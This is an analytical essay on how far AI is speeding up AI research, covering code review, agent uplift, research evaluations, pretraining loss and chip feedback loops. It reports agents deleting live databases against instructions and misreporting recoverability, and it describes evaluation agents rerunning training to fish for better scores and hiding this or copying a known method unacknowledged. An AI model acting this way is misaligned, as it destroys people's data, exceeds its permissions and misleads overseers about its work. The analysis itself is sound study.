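Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every change to its codebase for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is a real gain, since some very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the other two-thirds would still have reached customers, and the result doesn't include how many false alarms engineers would have had to read.

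A cheap automated check also weakens the case for human review. Suppose an AI reviewer costs 50 cents a change and catches a third of the errors, while a human review costs $20 and an error costs $2,000, as before. If an agent errs in 1.2 per cent of its changes, human review is worth paying for when it is the only check, because it prevents an average of $24 in losses per change. Once the AI reviewer has removed a third of the errors, human review prevents only $16 in losses, and the company saves money by dropping it. Its total cost per change falls from $20 to $16.50, but the share of changes with an undetected error rises from zero to 0.8 per cent. The decision is sensible on these numbers, but it removes the only reviewer who might have noticed a $10 million mistake.

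How much a second system helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two independent reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of errors will together miss 9 per cent. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they will still miss close to 30 per cent.

Automated checks are also replacing human approval of individual actions. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. It introduced a mode in which a second model blocks actions it classifies as risky and allows the rest. In a small set of real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second model missed 17 per cent. A person who approves nearly everything might well miss more, so the change could still be an improvement.

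Some of the evidence for trusting AI now comes from AI. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting as successes those where the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. Staff have also corrected Claude less often over the past year. That decline could reflect better work or less attentive staff, and is probably due to both.

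### What programmers complain about

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that he no longer prompts Claude himself and instead writes loops. These are programs that keep giving an agent work until a test or another model accepts the result. The programmer Armin Ronacher has tried working this way, but writes in his 2026 blog post *The Coming Loop* that he has had little success with it on code he cares about.

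Ronacher's main complaint is that agents patch around each fault locally. If a program sometimes saves a damaged record, a good engineer makes that impossible, whereas an agent tends to add code that copes with damaged records wherever they turn up. Each addition looks like extra safety, but after many rounds in a loop the program is full of fallbacks and duplicated code, and nobody can say which parts matter. He thinks hands-off tools were producing worse code in 2026 than more closely supervised ones had the previous autumn, partly because the agent now works for half an hour or more without anyone steering it.

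This is one experienced programmer's taste, and it conflicts with the view of many Anthropic staff that Claude's code was roughly as good as human code by May 2026. The two may be judging different things. A session counts as a success when the task gets done, while Ronacher worries about the state of the whole codebase after hundreds of successful sessions.

He also finds that loops work astonishingly well for some jobs, such as translating a program into another language, searching for speed improvements or scanning for security holes. The code in these jobs is either easy to check against an original or not meant to last. Much AI research code isn't meant to last either, because researchers often need a script only until an experiment ends. Companies may therefore find it easier to delegate AI research than a banking system, even though the consequences could be larger.

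The complaint most relevant to the deployment argument is about dependence. Ronacher describes teams where one AI model reads the logs after a fault and writes a patch, and another reviews it, sometimes with no human involved before the patch goes live. If such a team lost access to its models because of a price rise or a trade restriction, it might be unable to understand its own software. An Anthropic employee describes a mild version of this problem: on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

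### What happened after agents broke things

Several coding agents have damaged live systems since 2025, and the owners' responses show whether delegation can go backwards.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

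That December, according to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent Kiro resolve a problem, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A tool customers use to track spending was down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed human error, saying the engineer had broader permissions than intended, but it later made peer review mandatory for production access. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that, after further outages, Amazon was also requiring senior engineers to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed that report.

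Smaller organisations have had similar accidents. Early in 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs a free online course platform, let Claude Code manage his cloud infrastructure. It deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data within about a day. Grigorev stopped letting the agent run such commands, began reading every infrastructure plan himself and switched on protection against deletion. In April an agent in the coding tool Cursor found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

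So firms do restore checks, at least after a public embarrassment. This counts against any version of the trust premise in which AI systems' authority only grows. But these are a few well-known cases, and firms have more reason to announce that they have restored a check than that they haven't.

The restored checks were also narrow. Most of them concern deletion or access to live systems, and they limit the damage from a bad run, like the protected backups in the earlier example. Amazon and Replit kept selling their agents, and neither went back to having people write the code. This is probably the right response for an ordinary business, but it does little to slow a feedback loop in AI development, because an agent can write training code and run experiments without permission to delete customer data.

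## How much does AI speed up the making of AI?

Published answers to this question run from barely more than 1 times to 52 times, mostly because people are measuring different things. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- code written, usually counted in lines merged per engineer
- a worker's output, meaning how much one person gets done with AI compared with without it (the gain is called uplift)
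- research results, meaning findings and methods that hold up when somebody tests them
- the rate of progress in new models

A capability explosion requires new models to improve at an accelerating rate. A large increase in the amount of code written can lead to a much smaller increase in how fast models improve.

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them coding. An agent lets her write code eight times as fast, so her old week's work would take 26 hours, and she could do about 1.5 times as much of everything in a full week. Instead she keeps coding for 16 hours and has the agent build testing tools and tidy old scripts, which she finds about as useful as doing more of everything. Her output therefore rises by about half, although she merges eight times as much code as before.

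Her team's chips were already busy around the clock, so most of the extra experiments have to wait. The team finishes only 20 per cent more experiments each month, mainly because fewer crash, and its results rise by the same amount.

Besides research, new models also depend on chips and spending. By the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues given earlier, better chips and higher spending together multiply effective compute by 3.75 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 3, for a total of 11.25. If algorithms improve 1.2 times as fast, their yearly factor rises from 3 to about 3.7 and the total rises to 14. Effective compute then doubles 3.8 times a year instead of 3.5, so eight times as much code makes overall progress about 1.09 times as fast.

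Real companies may lose less of the speedup. They can buy more chips, and an agent that is good at choosing experiments could improve research results without writing more code.

### Code and output

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, once agents could work alone for longer. The company says the 8-fold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality.

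Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have tolerated the errors, so the four years are a poor measure of what it gained.

Researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, have tried to estimate the value of the extra code. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Under standard economic assumptions, he then found an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone in every model he tried. Others at METR disagree. The invented researcher's uplift is lower because much of her extra code is less valuable than the code she used to write, and outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's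 extra code is like that.

OpenAI has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding, so that share must have started at 1 per cent or less. Compute is an input, and doubling the compute used by agents does not necessarily double the useful work they produce.

Asking people about their output avoids counting lines of code but relies on their judgement. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought about the biases in such an estimate.

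A literal 4x productivity gain would be enormous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading, in which the AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee magically work four hours for each hour they work now, without burning out. Some respondents may instead have been thinking of how much AI speeds up a typical task they use it for.

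AI can speed up individual tasks far more than it raises a person's total output. METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, produced by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks where people had used the agent. But people use agents where agents help most. If a 13-fold saving applies to a fifth of a person's work, their total output rises by only 23 per cent.

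METR's survey of technical workers produced lower estimates than Anthropic's, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. When asked the same question about each date, respondents to METR's 2026 survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR suspects that these answers are too high. Its staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered an experiment in which people had badly misjudged their own speed.

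METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, yet believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. That result is now out of date. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially, but the trial method had run into problems. It requires people to do some tasks without AI, and developers give up more by doing so as AI gets more useful. If they keep the tasks AI would help with most out of the trial, or refuse to take part, the measured speed-up will be too small.

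The trial still gives a reason to distrust self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Two months later, METR (2026) compared the estimates of 8, 4 and 2 and recommended caution with all of them.

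### Can agents do the research?

AI agents are strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

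Anthropic warns against treating 52 as the speed-up for real training, because the result depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have usually already tuned the code used in a large training run. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is better evidence than either number alone.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 gave agents much more freedom to work on a research problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap a method could recover between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that got the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of it in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared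 their findings, recovered 97 per cent.

The agents worked for 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. They used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour, which is cheap for research labour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation because AI companies test most ideas on small models in the hope that they will work on large ones.

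Much of the rest of research is judgement about what to try next. Anthropic looked for moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human chose better. Over 129 moments, the judge preferred Opus 4.5's choice to the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent in April 2026.

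Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice had room for improvement, which gives almost any alternative an advantage. It therefore repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 per cent, a model would beat researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their choices had room for improvement. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is still informative, because both models faced the same moments.

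A model that does no better than a researcher overall could still give a useful second opinion if the researcher can tell when to rely on it.

Of 18 people who work with Anthropic's models every day, four thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, according to a survey for the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. In autumn 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a bolder forecast by extrapolating Anthropic's internal data on AI-led research and development. As quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. This implies that people were still leading it when he made the forecast.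 The forecast also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the earlier ones, which the next-step test gives some reason to doubt.

Faster research should eventually lead to more discoveries. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR plotted all the public data it could find to see whether any of the trends had changed. The discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, and that of mathematical results somewhat. Optimisations, such as faster ways to do a computation, are the closest of the three to AI research, and their discovery had not accelerated dramatically. But companies have good reasons to keep optimisations secret, and the data on mathematics went out of date within months, as OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results.

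### InnovationEval

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on the whole job at once. Its evaluation, InnovationEval, tests whether an agent can discover a new machine-learning method as good as one that people recently discovered (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model in the later stages of training teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch chose SDPO because the agents had never seen the paper about it.

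Two agents took the test, one running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for training), no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of running time and excluded gains from breaking the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15 per cent. This remaining gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to.

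Both agents claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Rerunning can produce a higher score because training is partly random. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

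This behaviour reduces uplift as well as trust, because a researcher who has to check every claim an agent makes loses some of the time the agent saved.

A lack of ideas only partly explains the failures. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and seemed to remember its details. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original SDPO, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper.

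InnovationEval compares two agents with one method, which people published because it worked, so its 15 per cent result does not mean that AI is 15 per cent as good as a human researcher. Nobody knows how many human teams would have found anything comparable with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting point, and it may well be very few. A second paper could produce a very different percentage. The agents also worked alone, so the result has little bearing on how much they help a researcher who steers them.

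Given this comparison, a company probably could not have replaced its research staff with these models in mid-2026 and carried on as before. The comparison also helps explain the 97 per cent in Anthropic's supervision project, where the agents had to beat a week's work by two people, a much lower bar than producing a method good enough to publish. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Both companies have released stronger models since.

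### Are new models improving faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR staff who did the assessment would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. They spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data that included scores for unreleased models.

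The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

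METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks other non-AI causes probably mattered in late 2025. Readers can't follow the reasoning much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

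Anthropic's statements are broadly consistent with this. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up of its research as substantial but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In late September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

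The best alternative explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), is that Anthropic's scores may have sped up because of a change in training methods that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that acceleration, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor, so each company has accelerated once.

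This fits an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI labour mattered in late 2025. However, METR had evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, and it still attributed most of the current pace to AI. The two accounts imply different future growth, because a new training method raises the growth rate once, while a strengthening feedback loop should keep raising it. On nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse public data, Anthropic's scores have followed a roughly straight line since the break.

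The uplift figures also provide a rough check on METR's 80 per cent. On Genewein and colleagues' growth factors, better algorithms supplied about 45 per cent of past progress. If AI added 0.7 to the overall rate entirely through better algorithms, they would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before. An uplift of 2 times per worker could hardly produce that, especially when experiments have to wait for chips, but an uplift of 4 times might. So either Anthropic's staff judged their own uplift more accurately than the sceptics thought, or AI contributed less to the speed-up, or the index overstates the kinds of progress where AI helps most. Even a real doubling would not have to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that it wasn't, with a figure of 9 per cent against the 15 required.

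### OpenAI's falling loss

Benchmarks are becoming less useful for working out how much AI speeds up AI development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 20 November 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Two days later, OpenAI published a measure that can't run out of hard questions the way benchmarks can.

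In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In the usual units, a model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 40 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76.

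OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss is between 0.70 and 0.68.

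Steady growth in training compute doesn't normally produce a curve like this. Each tenfold increase in compute usually removes a similar fraction of the loss that can still be removed, so each drop is smaller than the last. A faster fall requires either faster growth in compute or better methods and data.

The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from the later stages of training. Over the whole period of roughly four years, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of a little under 0.06 a year. The recent pace is less than three times that average.

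Some of the flat stretch could also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed the way it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and larger pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they were. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the whole curve is such an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little unseen text to test on.

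Even if the acceleration is real, AI labour may have contributed little to it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes it instead to OpenAI fixing its problems with pretraining, which it had struggled to scale up for two years. The company could then apply a backlog of ordinary human research and use computing power that it had previously been unable to exploit. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's arrival coincides almost exactly with the change in slope. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that any alternative needs to improve on it.

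Better data may have contributed too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training recipes. Their experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, but if the pattern holds at large scale, some of AI's contribution may have come through collecting and filtering text, which companies can delegate to AI more easily than inventing a new kind of network.

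Agents were writing code and running experiments at OpenAI throughout 2026, so they presumably contributed to the improvement. A curve of loss against time can't show how much, and METR's 80 per cent is a guess about a different company. Pachocki's forecast suggests that the agents' share has been modest so far. He writes that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he doesn't think it has happened yet.

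Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Anthropic's chief science officer made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) when he published his company's falling loss curve on 4 December. A company could therefore accelerate with no change in its loss, as OpenAI did in 2024, or lower its loss quickly because it had previously neglected pretraining. In the second case, the fall should slow once the company has applied its backlog of research. If OpenAI's loss is still dropping by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027 without a matching surge in training compute, a two-year backlog of human research will no longer be enough to explain the drop.

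## What happens when AI also improves the computing infrastructure it runs on?

The hypothetical researcher's extra experiments mostly had to wait because her team's chips were busy. AI could shorten that wait by getting more work out of each chip, or by helping to design and build more chips.

Most gains of this kind are one-off. Genewein and colleagues' factors imply that effective compute already grows 11.25-fold a year, so doubling what every chip can do, once, equals about three and a half months of ordinary growth. An explosion would require such gains to keep coming, and to come faster.

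### Getting more from existing chips

A model runs on a chip as a set of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs like these. Google's Gemini models write many versions of a program, automatic tests score them, and the next round starts from the best ones. AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

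The second figure is much smaller because the kernel is only one part of training. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent. If that cuts total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up roughly 5 per cent of the total, and even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that.

A faster kernel can go straight into the next training run, so AI development benefits quickly. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to tune kernels from weeks to days.

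Agents can gain more if they are free to change all the software around a model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Infra*, gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 20 systems for training models or serving them to users, some running on as many as 32 chips. The agents started from officially recommended set-ups and had to preserve the quality of the results. The best models achieved a median speed-up of about 1.3 times. Two-thirds of all 130 scored attempts produced a speed-up of more than 10 per cent, and one reached 6.1 times. Each agent had only one try at each task, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra used less than half of their time on average, so they might have found further improvements.

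*InfraRSI* (2026) describes a system built to speed up training. The system sped up four training jobs by an average factor of 1.83 and raised the share of the chips' theoretical capacity in use from 17.4 to 30.0 per cent. That is equivalent to about three months of ordinary growth, but the leading companies would probably gain less because their engineers have already tuned their training code.

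The language models in this system were bad at predicting which changes would help. Their forecasts correlated negatively with the measured results, and one model expected a 2 per cent gain from a change that brought 55 per cent. The system succeeded anyway because it could run each candidate and time it. This may be why agents do well at infrastructure while still struggling to invent new training methods, where a bad guess can waste weeks.

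### Scheduling and repair

A scheduler decides which machine in a cluster runs which job. If a machine has run out of memory, it can't take another job even when half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a simple formula for ranking machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google gained this capacity as soon as it started using the formula, without a new model or hardware. That is a lot of machines, but it equals only about one day of growth in effective compute. Further improvements to the scheduler can recover only the capacity it still wastes.

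Google gained this without giving an agent authority over its cluster. AlphaEvolve produced a few lines of code that engineers could read and test, and ordinary software has applied them since. The agent in the hypothetical company had far more authority, because it moved jobs and chose their order itself.

An engineer might want a formula like this just to lower the company's computing bill. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year. The same methods work in an AI laboratory, so cost-cutting can speed up AI development without anyone intending it. This is some of the best support for the "nobody decided" part of the argument.

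Companies have published little about how well agents repair failed training runs, though AISI lists fixing research infrastructure among agents' ordinary tasks. As with the idle chips in the invented company, the gain from these repairs can't exceed the time lost to crashes. The gain is immediate, because the saved hours go into the run already under way.

The closest measured example is how *InfraRSI* handles crashes in its own trials. About a third of 1,212 stored runs failed its checks, mostly because they crashed or never finished. *InfraRSI* uses these failures to estimate how much memory each setting needs. On one job, a setting that saved time needed 18 gibibytes more memory than the chips had. A tool that tries one change at a time would have discarded it, but *InfraRSI* combined it with settings that save memory, and the job ran 2.75 times as fast. Diagnosing a fault in a months-long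 run on thousands of chips is presumably much harder than learning from short trials.

### From a chip design to a working chip

A better chip design improves every chip made from it, but the benefit takes much longer to arrive. AlphaEvolve first contributed by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. Standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so this demonstrated AlphaEvolve's ability more than it improved the chip. By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for what to discard from a cache, a small store of fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months.

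OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, runs trained models. When OpenAI (2026) and the chipmaker Broadcom announced it in June, they said it had gone from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a design is ready for the factory, in nine months, and that OpenAI's models had sped up parts of the work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) adds that AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip. Huxiu reports that OpenAI puts the best improvement in power, performance and area at about 14 per cent. Greg Brockman has said he doesn't think any of the optimisations were beyond human designers. At least one was already on the engineers' list, but they would have needed another month to get to it.

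The nine months are only part of the delay. Jon Peddie Research dates the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the team started from scratch, and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, also puts the start of design work in mid-2024. OpenAI planned to begin using the chip by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only limited numbers that year and more in 2027. On that schedule, the whole process takes about two and a half years, including 13 months after tape-out, and by the end of it several newer generations of models have replaced the ones that helped with the design.

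AI can also shorten some of the later work, such as writing the new kernels a new chip needs. Using its coding agent Codex with Astra, OpenAI got three models that weren't in the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems. These results are for the whole chip, so we can't tell from them how much AI contributed. The chip isn't designed for training, but it could still speed up AI development by running research agents, or by handling customers' requests so that other chips are free for training.

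### Factories and buildings

Chip factories use lithography to print circuits onto silicon. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster, so its engineers can now simulate much larger pieces of a chip. Faster simulations don't make a factory's machines print faster. A better printing process might reach existing factories within months, but a new factory takes years to build.

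AI seems to contribute least to building data centres. The closest example in Google DeepMind's account concerns the electricity grid, where AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of power-flow problems for which a trained network could find a workable solution from 14 to over 88 per cent. That may help grid operators, but people would still have to build substations. AI-controlled cooling gets more out of existing buildings, and faster planning would do little for a site held up by a power shortage or local opposition. Large gains would probably require robots that can do construction work, and those gains would take years to benefit AI development.

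### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) groups this kind of work into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other programs, including kernels and schedulers. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories, run them and mine the raw materials.

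| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy available on Earth |

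All these estimates assume that AI does essentially all of the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The estimates of how much room there is for improvement are especially rough. The trillion-fold figure for software assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. It also assumes that software can close this gap and then become ten million times more efficient than the brain, though nobody knows whether the second step is possible.

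Forethought expects the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual, and because AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data needed to automate them. Chip design would come next because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in other companies, the tasks are more varied, and many experiments need physical equipment. Chip production would come last because it involves physical work throughout the supply chain, and robotics has progressed slowly. Software improvements would also bring benefits soonest, so a company in a hurry would start with them.

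These delays greatly affect how fast gains compound. A loop that takes three months can run eight times in two years, and if each run adds 10 per cent, the total more than doubles. A loop that takes 13 months, as long as Jalapeño needed after tape-out, runs fewer than two times in the same period, so each run would have to add about 50 per cent to match that growth.

The slower loops matter most if software improvements run out. Forethought considers chip production the most likely of the three to keep accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, provided they don't run short of materials. In one of its scenarios, a rapid software explosion stalls after roughly a thousand-fold gain, and the slower loops drive later growth. The order in which the loops start applies only to full automation. AI already helps with chip design, even though people still do much of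 the work on software.

### Why the gains may come in spurts

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI makes that process twice as efficient, the total falls to $75 million, so the company gets 1.33 times as much training for its money. A second doubling lowers the total to $62.5 million, which buys 1.2 times as much training as after the first, and a third adds a factor of only 1.11. Even if AI makes the process free, the other one still costs $50 million, so the total can't fall by more than half.

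Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt. Progress may accelerate for a while, but it then slows because the part that AI improves no longer accounts for much of the cost.

A spurt can also end because the improved part reaches its own limit. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Wu and colleagues calculated this limit for all 20 of their tasks. The four training jobs started at between 36 and 68 per cent of the hardware's theoretical maximum, so perfect software would make them 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast. Even a 2.7-fold speedup equals only about five months of ordinary growth. Three of the other jobs started below 10 per cent, so they have far more room to improve. Two of those ran on Huawei's Ascend chips, whose software programmers have probably had less time to tune.

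For the gains to continue, AI would have to start improving the part that now limits progress. In the training example, once the first process is nearly free, the other accounts for nearly all of the cost, so halving its cost would almost halve the total again. Improving that part could be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as with the speed of a finished model, and less with designing new kinds of network, where checking takes many.

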